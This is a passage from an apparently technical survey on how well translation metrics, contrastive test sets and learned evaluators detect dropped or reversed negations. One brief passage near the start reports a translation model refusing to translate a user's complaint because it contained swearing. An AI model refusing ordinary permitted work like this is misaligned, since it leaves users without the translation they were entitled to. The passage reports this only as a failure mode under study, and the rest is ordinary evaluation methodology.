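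Training a model specifically for translation does not remove the problem. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes answers in the wrong language as a common failure, and TowerInstruct, a translation model, tended to give them when asked to translate from Czech into Ukrainian. Vasileva and Sim also found refusals. One model apologised for not translating a complaint about a file that would not open, because the complaint contained swearing. A refusal loses the source's negation along with the rest of its content, but a format check is enough to detect the refusal.

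A translation can also have faults of both form and meaning, as the rooms translation did when it reversed the meaning and added extra Portuguese. Jelassi and colleagues report that their BLEU-trained translation model typically fails by drifting into lists of other languages and stopping partway through a word.

None of these studies measured whether outputs with format faults also contain more negation errors. If they do, a high rate of format faults would be a warning about the model as a whole. But even a strong correlation would not show that the outputs that pass the format checks kept their negations.

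### Scoring form is harder than it looks

Format checks are still needed even with a good learned metric. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* notes that COMET, a learned metric, may still give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian.

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested metrics on several kinds of malformed output. For 18 Japanese texts to be translated into Chinese, they had each metric score two candidates with the right content, one entirely in English and the other in a mixture of English and Chinese. COMETKiwi scored the English text higher in 17 cases, as did UvA-MT, a metric based on the probability that a language model gives the translation. MetricX-25 did so in 16. Two other new metrics nearly always scored the mixture higher, as did BLEU, chrF and the other older metrics that use a reference.

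It is odd for a metric to give a higher score to a candidate with no Chinese in it at all, though the researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to score mixed text. Their results for empty output are even odder. MetricX-25 gave empty translations scores around the middle of its range, and a metric called mr7.2.1 put some empty translations of full segments in the top half. UvA-MT handled empty translations well, but it rated a barely trained system, whose output was almost entirely nonsense, about as highly as the systems entered in the 2025 contest.

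These experiments are small (the empty-string test had 40 items), and the researchers present the one on mixed language as a proof of concept. Still, each metric was very consistent across the 18 texts. A language identifier and a test for empty output take almost no compute and catch errors that some much larger models miss. However, the identifier can easily confuse closely related languages or misidentify very short texts.

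### How chrF treats a missing cue

On BLEU, the reversed rooms sentence beat two translations that had kept the negation. chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words, which makes it more forgiving of different word endings. It combines two numbers:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the output's character runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. Both are averaged over runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. The 5 and the 4 come from the usual setting, which gives R more weight than P, so an omission lowers the score more than an addition does.

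For example, two translations might each differ in one place from the reference *Il n'y a plus de chambres disponibles* ("There are no more rooms available").

| Translation | In English | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| *Il y a plus de chambres disponibles.* | There are more rooms available. | 89.2 |
| *Il n'y a plus de chambres libres.* | There are no more rooms free. | 66.7 |

The false translation scores more than 22 points higher than the correct one because it lacks two characters of the reference, while the correct one replaces a twelve-character word (counting the full stop) with a shorter synonym.

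chrF does better on the sentences that the fine-tuned models actually wrote. The reversed sentence scores 53.0, below the SFT model's 59.8 and EBFT's 64.2, so chrF puts them in the right order where BLEU did not. The missing *n'* accounts for part of that. With it restored, the reversed sentence would score 62.5 and overtake the SFT model's. So chrF is not blind to the negation. It simply has no reason to treat those two characters as more important than any other two, and whether a flip ends up above or below a correct translation depends on how the rest of each sentence happens to be worded.

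The penalty also shrinks as sentences get longer. If an English reference has 150 characters, not counting spaces, a translation that matches it except for a missing "not" would lose about three points out of 100. A translation would usually lose more for using a different but equally good verb.

Nguyen and colleagues used chrF and COMET only to measure the general quality of their models' ordinary translations. They used a language model to check whether the negation was preserved.

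### Do overlap scores agree less with people on negated sentences?

In 2020, Hossain and colleagues ranked the systems in the 2018 and 2019 WMT contests by human score and by three overlap metrics, separately for sentences with and without negation. The metrics were BLEU, chrF++ (chrF with whole words added) and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

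Some of the drops were large. For Chinese into English in 2018, BLEU's agreement with the human ranking was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it. For Russian into English in 2019, it fell from 0.71 to 0.42. There were exceptions, such as English into Turkish, where agreement was higher on the negated sentences (0.79 against 0.57).

The study covers 20 comparisons. In one of them, Turkish into English in 2018, none of the metrics had a significant correlation with the human ranking. Averaging over the other 19 gives this picture:

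| Average Kendall's tau | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| chrF++ | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| METEOR | 0.80 | 0.68 |

BLEU, chrF++ and METEOR all agreed less with human judgments when negation was present. Hossain and colleagues conclude that chrF++ and METEOR suit negated sentences better than BLEU does. On average, chrF++ did slightly better than BLEU, but METEOR did worse, mostly because of one very poor result for English into Chinese.

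Part of the drop in the table may come from the smaller sample rather than from overlap metrics misjudging negation. Only 10 to 20 percent of the sentences were negated, and a ranking based on a few hundred sentences is noisier than one based on well over a thousand, so agreement would fall somewhat for any subset of that size. A fairer test would have compared the negated sentences with an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The correlations also measure agreement on the ranking of whole systems, so they don't show how a metric scores a particular sentence that has lost its "not".

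### Reversed restaurant reviews

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested individual sentences. They were interested in translations that reverse the feeling of a text, which can happen through a missing negation but also through a mistranslated idiom, hashtag or ambiguous word. They took 100 English restaurant reviews and edited each by hand in four ways. "But the staff was so horrible to us", for example, became

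- "But the staff was so horrible to him" (one harmless change),
- "But the staff was so nice to us" (one critical change),
- "But the staff was so nice to him" (one of each), and
- "But the team was so to him" (nonsense).

They then scored each edited version as if it were a translation and the original were the reference. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average gap between a harmless and a critical change was at most 3 points for any of the metrics. Only the nonsense scored much lower. BERTScore is included because it compares the numerical representations that a language model, BERT, gives to the words of the two sentences, instead of counting shared words. It still averaged 0.85 out of 1 for a critical change. The researchers attributed this to opposites such as "great" and "terrible" appearing in similar contexts and so getting similar representations.

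Swapping "him" and "us" is harmless only to the sentiment. It still changes the meaning, so a metric that penalises both the swap and the lost negation is not entirely wrong. But a reader choosing a restaurant would mind the lost negation far more.

The team also scored translations of 1,700 real tweets. One was an Arabic tweet whose correct translation ends "may God not forgive you". Twitter's translation dropped the "not", yet its METEOR score was 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the correct version. METEOR can give less weight to function words, which carry little content by themselves and include "not". This is reasonable for "the" and "of", but here it reduced the penalty for losing a word that reversed the meaning.

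Another pair of examples is worse, because the mistranslation scored at least as high as the faithful translation on all three metrics. The mistranslation turned "this amount of happiness" into "this amount of anger" and scored 0.65 on BLEU, 0.47 on METEOR and 0.89 on BERTScore. The other translation, of a different tweet, replaced "Sweetie like clouds" with "My love is like clouds". Annotators considered it faithful in sentiment, but it scored 0.65 on BLEU, 0.44 on METEOR and 0.52 on BERTScore.

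Both studies predate translation by large language models, so they don't show how often current systems make such errors. Their findings about BLEU and chrF, from 2020 and 2021, still apply because the metrics are fixed formulas that penalize a missing "not" the same way now as they did then. The metrics may even miss the error more easily as translation systems improve, since a fluent translation with one wrong word matches its reference nearly everywhere else.

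### How an average hides five reversed sentences

Averaging hides several reversed sentences almost as well as it hides one. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 contain a negation, which is about the share that Hossain and colleagues found at the low end. A model reverses 5 of the 100. Suppose also that each flip costs 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is generous for an overlap metric. The average then falls by

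5 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.001.

Differences between systems are usually much larger than the effect of the five flips. In the experiment with the rooms sentence, EBFT's average COMET score across the three test sets was 0.008 higher than SFT's, which is 8 times that effect. At 0.2 per flip, a model would have to reverse 40 of its 100 negated sentences to lose that much.

Occasionally two systems are so close that 0.001 would change their order. In the 2019 contest for Russian into English, the third and fourth systems had human scores of 0.122 and 0.121 (in standard deviations, so not on the same scale as COMET). On negated sentences alone, the fourth system was well ahead, with 0.091 against 0.044. But a difference of 0.001 in the overall average is no reason to look for negation errors, because a slightly better choice of nouns could produce it just as easily.

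Averaging over only the 100 negated sentences makes the effect ten times as large, but at 0.01 it is still small. Counting the flips directly gives a polarity preservation rate of 95 percent, which means that one negation in twenty was reversed, an error few developers would overlook.

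## Contrastive test sets for translation models

A contrastive test set pairs a correct translation with a copy that contains one deliberate error, and researchers check which of the two the model assigns the higher probability. Unlike counting reversed translations, this doesn't require a person or program to read what the model wrote. Sennrich (2016) introduced the method to machine translation in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, and negation was one of the first features tested. Researchers still use it for other features, such as pronouns in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

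### Scoring a pair

The tester starts with a source sentence x and a correct translation, then makes a copy of the translation with its polarity reversed. The score of each version y is log p(y | x), the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which is the negative of the SFT loss.

The model gets a pair right if log p(correct | source) is greater than log p(reversed | source). Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right.

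Suppose the source is "The room is not free" and the test compares the correct translation, *Das Zimmer ist nicht frei*, with *Das Zimmer ist frei*. The two are identical up to *ist*. If the model then assigns *nicht* a probability of 0.90 and *frei* after it 0.80, *nicht frei* has a probability of 0.72. If the model assigns *frei* directly after *ist* a probability of only 0.05, the correct version scores much higher (−0.33 against −3.00 in natural logarithms).

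Sennrich and many later researchers divide the score by the translation's length, because every extra token lowers the total. Dividing by length slightly favours the longer version, which is correct when the error deletes *nicht* and wrong when it adds one.

The method needs the model's probabilities for a supplied text, which many commercial services do not provide. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) instead shows the model both translations and asks it to answer "Choice: 1" or "Choice: 2". This tests whether the model can recognise an error when asked, which is a different skill from translating. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a grammar test for many languages, says the best way to test instruction-trained models on such pairs is debated.

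### LingEval97

Sennrich's test set, LingEval97, has about 97,000 English–German pairs, built from 22,191 sentences in WMT's news tests. Of these pairs, 26,803 test polarity. A program created the polarity errors by adding or deleting *nicht* ("not"), replacing *ein* ("a") with *kein* ("no") or the reverse, and adding or removing the prefix *un-*. For example, it changed *das Timing ist unsicher* ("the timing is uncertain") to *das Timing ist sicher* ("the timing is certain").

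Sennrich tested three neural systems trained for the study and the top-ranked system from WMT's 2016 contest.

| Error in the reversed version | Pairs | Accuracy, three trained systems | Accuracy, top 2016 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nicht* added | 1,297 | 92.1–94.8% | 97.1% |
| *ein* changed to *kein* | 10,219 | 98.9–99.1% | 99.7% |
| *un-* added | 11,244 | 97.1–98.8% | 98.0% |
| *nicht* deleted | 2,919 | 91.0–93.0% | 93.6% |
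| *kein* changed to *ein* | 538 | 85.1–88.7% | 92.0% |
| *un-* removed | 586 | 78.8–86.5% | 88.4% |

Overall, every system did worse on deleted negations than on added ones; the top system got 92.7 percent of deletions and 98.7 percent of additions right. Dividing scores by length doesn't explain the gap, because it works against the shorter version, which is the wrong one when a negation is deleted. Sennrich estimated that a person would get 98.5 percent of the deletion pairs right, and that the rest were undecidable or had faulty references, so most of the systems' errors were real ranking mistakes.

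Pairs that add a negation outnumber pairs that delete one by more than five to one, so a single polarity score is misleading. The top system scored 97.8 percent across all the pairs, but it preferred the wrong version, such as "certain" instead of "uncertain", in more than one in nine of the pairs with *un-* removed.

Tang and colleagues later used the set to compare types of neural network and found the Transformer up to 8 points more accurate than Sennrich's older models. They also made a Chinese set with 2,005 deletions and 3,062 additions. Editing by hand let them keep the sentences grammatical, but they used only five negation cues.

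### Ranking the right sentence and writing the wrong one

A contrastive test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences it did not write, so a model can pass the test and still drop the negation when it translates. Suppose a model gives *Il n'y a plus de chambres disponibles* a probability of 0.02 and the same sentence without *n'* a probability of 0.01. The test counts this as a success. But the model might also give 0.05 to *Puis il y a plus de chambres*, which is not in the pair, and so be more likely to write that there are more rooms.

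A system can also fail a contrastive test on a sentence it translates correctly. One of Sennrich's source sentences is "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half." The German reference puts "the best opportunities" first, and a character-based system gave a higher probability to a copy with the wrong verb ending. When it translated freely, the system began with "Robert Lewandowski" and made no mistake. The negative log probability per character was 0.046 for its own translation, 0.551 for the reference and 0.507 for the faulty copy, so the test compared two sentences that the system was very unlikely to write.

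*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) gives the same warning about its own test set, ContraPro, whose pairs translate English "it" as German *er*, *sie* or *es*. Later studies used ContraPro to measure how far ranking and writing can diverge. In *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) compared two document-translation systems that ranked the pronouns about equally well, with 76.5 and 77.9 percent correct. When the systems translated freely, they wrote the right pronoun in 47.8 and 70.5 percent of cases. The free test covered only pronouns that refer to an earlier sentence, so its scores are not directly comparable with the ranking scores, but they can be compared between the two systems. The weaker system wrote *es* far too often, getting 94 percent of the *es* cases right but only 21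 percent of the *er* cases.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt then gave the systems the reference translation up to the word before the pronoun and let them continue. The weaker system rose to 72.2 percent and the difference disappeared. Contrastive scoring helps a model in the same way, because the model reads the human translator's words up to the point where the two versions differ.

*Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tested nine language models on similar pronoun pairs, including versions of ALMA and Tower, which are fine-tuned for translation. For English to French, one Tower model ranked 88.1 percent of pairs correctly and one ALMA model only 9.8 percent, yet in free translation they scored nearly the same, at 36.3 and 34.4 percent. Guessing between two French versions would give 50 percent, so something about the sentences or the scoring must have favoured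 the wrong pronoun in the ALMA model's ranking.

The disagreement extends to individual items. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (*Agree to Disagree?*, 2025) adapted three English tests of whether models use people's correct pronouns so that each could be scored from either the model's probabilities or its free writing. The two methods gave conflicting results for 20.2 percent of items. On one of the tests, the correlation between them ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun, so failing an item by one method barely predicted failing it by the other.

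All this evidence concerns pronouns. The gap may well be smaller for negation, because a negation is usually in the sentence being translated, whereas the right pronoun often depends on an earlier sentence. Tang and colleagues' Transformer got similar average results when it ranked pairs and when the team checked its translations by hand, but the averages could match even if the errors were in different sentences.

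### Human-written and machine-written references

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, studied negation pairs. They suspected that contrastive tests overstate errors when the references are unlike anything the model would write. They first tested this with an error that translation systems almost never make, replacing a random noun with *Ding* ("thing"). A small German system, trained to imitate a larger one's translations, scored the version with *Ding* higher in 5.3 percent of pairs. Taken at face value, that result would wrongly suggest that the system regularly makes this error when translating.

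They then replaced the human references with translations from four commercial services and made the same errors in those.

| Deleted cue | Human references: large system | Human references: small system | Machine references: large system | Machine references: small system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nicht* | 95.5% | 87.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| *kein* | 95.3% | 90.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| *un-* | 94.0% | 78.3% | 96.7% | 93.9% |

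The small system's apparent error rate for *nicht* fell from 12.1 to 1.2 percent without any change to the system. Part of the drop may come from easier sentences. Vamvas and Sennrich usually kept a machine reference only if it contained the same negation word as the human one, which cut the *nicht* pairs from 2,561 to 888 and probably removed many awkward cases. They consider this bias desirable because they wanted pairs that resemble real output, but it is less desirable when looking for rare failures.

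A fine-tuned language model may therefore get a low contrastive score partly because of the style of the references. Developers often train these models on machine translations, as Lumen's developers did where they had no reliable human translations. A model trained this way could rank human-written pairs badly but still keep negations when it translates.

### What automatic edits leave out

A model can also get a pair right without using the source. German uses *sondern* for "but" after a negation, as in *nicht heute, sondern morgen* ("not today but tomorrow"). If a program deletes *nicht*, the remaining *sondern* makes the sentence ungrammatical, and a model could reject it for that reason alone. The program that made pairs for *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* had a related problem, because it substituted words without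 ensuring that they were in the right grammatical form.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for comparing the probabilities of two sentences that convey closely matched messages but differ in grammaticality. The sentences in a negation pair differ in meaning by design, so plausibility also affects their probabilities. "The hotel has no roof" is less likely to be said than "The hotel has a roof", so a model may give the affirmative translation a higher probability regardless of the source. One remedy is to score both translations twice, once with the negated source and once with an affirmative one, and check that the more probable translation changes with the source.

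LingEval97 covers *nicht*, *kein* and *un-*, but not *nie* ("never"), *ohne* ("without"), the suffix *-los* ("-less") or verbs such as "fail" and "refuse". It also tests only errors that its rules can produce, so it does not test for negation attached to the wrong part of the sentence. In some pairs, deleting *nicht* from *nicht mehr* ("no longer") would leave *mehr* ("more"), much as in the rooms example, but the published results do not list these pairs separately.

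A French version of the rooms pair would have a further problem, because the copy without *n'* could pass as casual French for the correct meaning. A model might give that copy a high probability only because it was trained on a lot of informal French. The reversed version would need an unambiguous word for "more", such as *davantage*, although the two versions would then differ in more than one place.

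### Test sentences in the training data

Developers like to train translation models on old test sets because professionals translated them. Xu and colleagues' ALMA data includes the test split of Flores-200, so a negation test built from Flores would not be a clean test of the models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on it, at least in the languages the data covers. *IKUN for WMT24 General MT Task* (2024) describes a system fine-tuned on Flores-200 and on WMT sets from 2016 to 2023, which overlap with the sources of LingEval97.

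Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of adding test translations to the pretraining data of two models. Scores rose by up to 30 BLEU points for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 9 for the 1-billion-parameter model. About 10 percent of their test examples were already in the public data they had collected. In a contrastive test, a model that has memorised the reference would score it above any altered copy, whether or not the model can translate the negation correctly.

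Changing the source doesn't reliably prevent this. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Bloomz, which had been trained on Flores, often reproduced memorised translations even after the researchers paraphrased the source or replaced the names in it. They did not try adding a "not", but a model that has memorised the translation of an affirmative sentence might also write it for the negated version. A Flores-based test could then find flips caused by memorisation that would not occur with new text.

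New, unpublished sentences avoid both problems for a while. Under WMT's 2026 call for test suites, outside researchers submit source sentences, the contest systems translate them, and the researchers assess the translations. WMT then publishes the sentences, and developers can train on them.

### Translating matched sentences freely

The more direct method is to have the model translate pairs of source sentences, such as "The pool is open" and "The pool is not open", and check the polarity of each translation. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Mini-minus-4 and FLORES-minus-4 before their steering experiments. A model passes a pair only if it affirms the first sentence and negates the second. The affirmative sentence catches added negations, so a model that writes "not" everywhere can't get a perfect score.

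The polarity of a free translation is hard to test. A program that looks for "not" will wrongly mark "dissatisfied" as an error, and a human or LLM judge costs more and makes mistakes too. But unlike a contrastive pair, free translation shows the sentence a user would receive, including wordings that nobody anticipated.

To find out whether fine-tuning causes dropped negations, a developer would translate the same sentences with the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompt and decoding method. Suppose the results for 500 negated sentences are as follows:

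| | Kept after fine-tuning | Lost after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept before** | 490 | 6 |
| **Lost before** | 1 | 3 |

The error rate has gone from 4 in 500 to 9 in 500, or from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. McNemar's test uses only the seven sentences whose result changed. If fine-tuning were as likely to repair a negation as to break one, each of the seven would be like a coin toss. Of the 128 possible outcomes, 8 have at least six new flips and 8 have at least six repairs, so

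p = 16 / 128 = 0.125

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning was harmless. Six new flips and no repairs would have given p = 0.031. Because a single sentence determines whether the result falls below the threshold, someone who knows both languages should read all seven sentences.

If fine-tuning broke 1.2 percent of negations and repaired 0.2 percent, a test with 500 negated sentences would give a significant result only about three times in ten. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the developer would need roughly 1,200. That is about half as many as the developer would need if the two versions translated separate samples, because pairing removes the differences in difficulty between sentences.

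The true rate of new flips may be above zero even when a test set shows none. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n sentences is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on r of about 3/n, which is 0.6 percent for 500 sentences. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 sentences with no new flips.

These bounds apply only to sentences like the ones in the test. A developer would learn little about how the model translates "no more" or "without" from five hundred variations on "She is not at the store". If the 500 sentences were divided evenly among ten cues, a perfect result for any one cue would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6 percent, so a test of *ne ... plus* alone needs several hundred sentences.

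## Learned metrics and their sensitivity to negation

Testing a model on freely written translations leaves developers with thousands of sentences to check for polarity. Learned metrics can score them all with little effort and depend less on exact wording than BLEU or chrF. In published tests, at least in German, a translation with reversed polarity usually scores lower than a correct one, but sometimes the penalty is only about as large as for a missing noun.

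### From sentences to a score

The metrics differ in which texts they compare and in how they turn the comparison into a number.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | How it produces a score |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | reference | matches tokens by similarity, with no training on ratings |
| BLEURT | reference | encodes the texts with BERT, then predicts a rating |
| COMET | source and reference | encodes each text as a list of numbers, then predicts a rating |
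| CometKiwi | source | encodes both texts together, then predicts a rating |
| xCOMET | source and reference | predicts a rating and marks the errors |
| MetricX | source, reference or both | predicts a rating with a large fine-tuned model |
| GEMBA | source | prompts a general language model for a score or a list of errors |

BERTScore starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to each token in its context. For every token in the reference, it finds the most similar token in the translation. For a reference with m tokens r_1 to r_m and a translation with tokens h_j, the recall is

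R = (1/m) Σ max_j cos(r_i, h_j), summed over i = 1 to m

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Precision P is the same calculation with the translation and reference swapped, and the score is 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a reference has 12 tokens and a translation lacks only its "not". If the other 11 tokens match at 0.98 and the closest match for "not" is 0.70, the score is 0.97. A correct translation with two synonyms that match at 0.85 would score 0.96. These similarities are invented, but they show how a translation that drops the negation can score higher than a correct one, as in the BLEU calculation for the rooms sentence.

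COMET adds training. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, describes its score as

score = f_θ(enc(s), enc(h), enc(r))

where s is the source, h the translation and r the reference. The encoder, enc, is a multilingual language model, and f_θ is a small network that predicts the rating a person would give. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the widely used 2022 version (COMET-22) learned mostly from ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019.

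MetricX-25 is a much larger model, built on Gemma 3 12B and trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023. Earlier versions give an error score from 0 (perfect) to 25 (*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers often put a minus sign before the score so that higher is better.

GEMBA needs no training on ratings. Its second version prompts a language model to list errors before giving a score from 0 to 100. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* that it does this ten times for each segment and combines the results.

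### Why a negated sentence can look similar

BERT, the model behind BLEURT and the original BERTScore, handles negation poorly. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an experiment by Ettinger in which BERT completed sentences that say what category a thing belongs to. BERT predicted the same category whether or not the sentence contained "not". In a similar study, BERT got the completions right after fine-tuning on a negation task, so it can learn the difference.

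Even an encoder that represents negation well can produce similar embeddings for sentences with opposite meanings. Suppose two sentence embeddings have length 1 and differ only by a vector of length 0.3 along the negation direction. Their cosine similarity is 1 − 0.3²/2, or about 0.96. A trained metric can do better than cosine similarity by giving that direction more weight, but only if its training data contains enough negation errors that human raters scored low.

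Negation errors are probably scarce in the translations that COMET-22 learned from. If negation and errors in translating it were as common there as Hossain and colleagues found, one or two in a hundred translations would have a negation error. Ratings of today's better systems would include even fewer.

The way people rate translations also limits the penalty for a dropped negation. In the error-marking scheme that supplies some of MetricX's training data, a minor error usually carries a penalty of one point and a major error five. An annotator who marks a reversed meaning as one major error therefore gives the sentence the same score as a faithful one with five minor errors.

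FACET, the prompted metric that Kim and colleagues built, has a similar limit. Its separate accuracy check compares the translation with the source and looks for omissions, which is the right check for a missing "not". But FACET rates each error from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings. A translation whose only error is a reversed meaning would lose at most 4 points if FACET counted the reversal once, while a faithful translation with five slight wording changes would lose 5.

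COMET also depends heavily on the reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports that the average COMET score on 6,902 examples fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with mismatched sources, and to 0.45 with mismatched references. If a reference has lost its negation, COMET is therefore likely to score a translation with the same error higher than a correct one. This matters more now that WMT makes some of its references by editing machine output.

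### Three challenge sets

A challenge set for metrics works like a contrastive test for translation models, except that the metric scores the two translations. The three sets most directly relevant to negation construct their pairs differently.

DEMETR, which Karpinska and colleagues published in 2022, tests a metric by making one edit to a translation, such as negating it, replacing a word with its antonym or removing a noun, and measuring how far the metric's score falls. Anschütz and colleagues report these falls for BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT. Negation lowered its score by 0.15 on average, an antonym by 0.09, removing a noun by 0.14, and substituting an unrelated translation by 0.81. BLEURT-20 does respond to negation, but its score falls only slightly more than it does when a noun is removed.

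Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, assembled 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. Some examples compare a translation that uses a synonym with one that uses an antonym. If the reference is "The room was cold", for instance, one translation might have "chilly" and the other "warm". Each differs from the reference by one word, so counting shared words doesn't distinguish them. The omission examples are less useful for negation because they drop whole phrases, such as a mention of cities on the Danube. A metric that detects a gap of that size may still miss a dropped "not". Based on their overall results, the researchers recommend that metrics give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference.

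DFKI's challenge set uses real errors instead of edits. Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Metrics are better in evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs*, built it from about 100 systems' outputs on DFKI's translation test suite between 2019 and 2024, along with the existing verdicts on which outputs were right. Every example combines a source s, a wrong output t̂, a right output t and another right output r that serves as the reference. A metric M has the accuracy

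acc = (number of pairs with M(s, t̂, r) < M(s, t, r)) / (number of pairs)

The inequality is strict, so a metric that gives both outputs the same score gets the pair wrong.

### DFKI's results on negation

The table shows the negation results for translation from English. A metric that assigned random scores without ties would get about 50 percent.

| Metric | Uses a reference | German (506 pairs) | Russian (346 pairs) |
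|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA | no | 97.4% | 42.5% |
| CometKiwi | no | 95.3% | 49.4% |
| MetricX-24-QE | no | 93.9% | 57.8% |
| COMET-22 | yes | 92.9% | 67.3% |
| BLEURT-20 | yes | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| xCOMET | yes | 91.1% | 49.4% |
| MetricX-24 | yes | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| BERTScore | yes | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| chrF | yes | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| BLEU | yes | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| Control (translation only) | no | 74.5% | 41.3% |

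In German, the learned and prompted metrics clearly beat word-overlap metrics on negation. GEMBA did best, although it scored below chrF on average across all error types. Most metrics still missed about one negation error in ten, which Avramidis and colleagues find noteworthy because such errors matter so much.

The German results are less impressive when compared with those of the control, a trained metric given neither the source nor the reference. It cannot check whether a translation has the right polarity, yet it ranked 74.5 percent of the pairs correctly. The two outputs in a pair usually come from different systems, and a system that mishandles a negation probably makes other mistakes in the same sentence, so a metric can rank the right output higher because it is more fluent. GEMBA's 97.4 percent is well above the control's score, so it must be responding to more than fluency, but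 the test doesn't show how much of that is negation.

In Russian, the order is almost reversed. chrF did best, while GEMBA and CometKiwi were no better than guessing. The paper doesn't explain this, and the cause is unknown. In the table, the control scored below 50 percent, so the wrong Russian outputs tended to read better than the right ones. This makes it unlikely that the result comes mainly from outputs that dropped *ne* ("not") from sentences that already had a word like *nikto* ("nobody"). Russian requires *ne* before the verb in those sentences too, so leaving it out is ungrammatical, and the control should have detected that.

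References also helped more in Russian than in German. In Russian, MetricX-24 scored 65.3 percent with a reference and its reference-free version scored 57.8 percent, while in German the reference-free version was slightly better. The difference between correct and wrong Russian outputs seems easier to detect by comparing them with a reference than with the English source. Perhaps the correct outputs share a standard phrase that the wrong ones lack, or perhaps DFKI's rules marked some acceptable translations as wrong.

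Ties may account for part of GEMBA's low score. In one small German category, sentences with multiple connectors, GEMBA got 0 of 25 pairs right, which is hard to explain unless it gave both outputs the same score. Ties are unlikely to explain CometKiwi's result, because its scores have many decimal places.

Both sets are also less varied than their size suggests. DFKI's 2024 test of German translation had only 19 negation sentences, so the 506 pairs must reuse the same few source sentences many times. If the Russian set is built the same way, two or three odd sentences could have caused the whole reversal. Someone who knows Russian could probably tell whether they did by reading the 346 pairs.

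A cleaner test would score both translations against a negated source and then against an affirmative one, as with contrastive pairs. The control would always fail this test because it gives a translation the same score with either source. BERTScore and other metrics that compare a translation only with a reference would need a matching reference for each source.

### Ranking a pair and raising an alarm

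In practice, a developer has one translation of each sentence and no correct version to compare it with. If a translation reverses the meaning, its score must be low enough to stand out among thousands of unrelated sentences, some of which score low because they are long or unusual.

Suppose a metric's scores for correct translations are normally distributed with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and reversing a translation's meaning always lowers its score by 0.05. The metric then scores every correct translation above its reversed version. But if the developer sets a threshold of 0.67, which flags only 5 percent of correct translations, it flags just 15 percent of reversed ones. If the model reverses 100 out of 10,000 negated sentences, the threshold flags about 510 translations, of which about 15 are reversed. If a reversal lowered the score by 0.15, the same threshold would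 flag 59 percent of reversed translations.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, designed a prompted metric with this difficulty in mind. They chose their prompt and model with ROC analysis, which plots the share of bad translations caught against the share of good ones wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random bad translation scores lower than a random good one. In the example above, it would be only 0.67, even though the metric ranks every matched pair correctly.

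They also looked at the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the alarms match the real errors at one threshold:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and FP are the true and false alarms, and TN and FN are the translations passed correctly and incorrectly. An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The example above, with its 15 real alarms, gets about 0.05. Garland and Berger found that, of two metrics with similar ROC curves, one had a slightly higher best MCC, but the other stayed near its best over a wider range of thresholds. They preferred the wider range because the best threshold for one year's data may not suit the next. Similarly, the best threshold for catching reversed sentences in news may not suit hotel listings.

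A score threshold cannot work if serious errors score higher than mild ones. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports this for social media posts, where average scores rose with the severity of the error, by 7 percent for CometKiwi and 31 percent for xCOMET. The errors were cultural, and the paper attributes the pattern to overly literal translations, which match the source word for word but fail to convey the intended meaning. A dropped negation is a different kind of error, but it can also leave nearly every other word matching, so the result is a reason for caution with informal text such as the Reddit comments that the rooms sentence came from.

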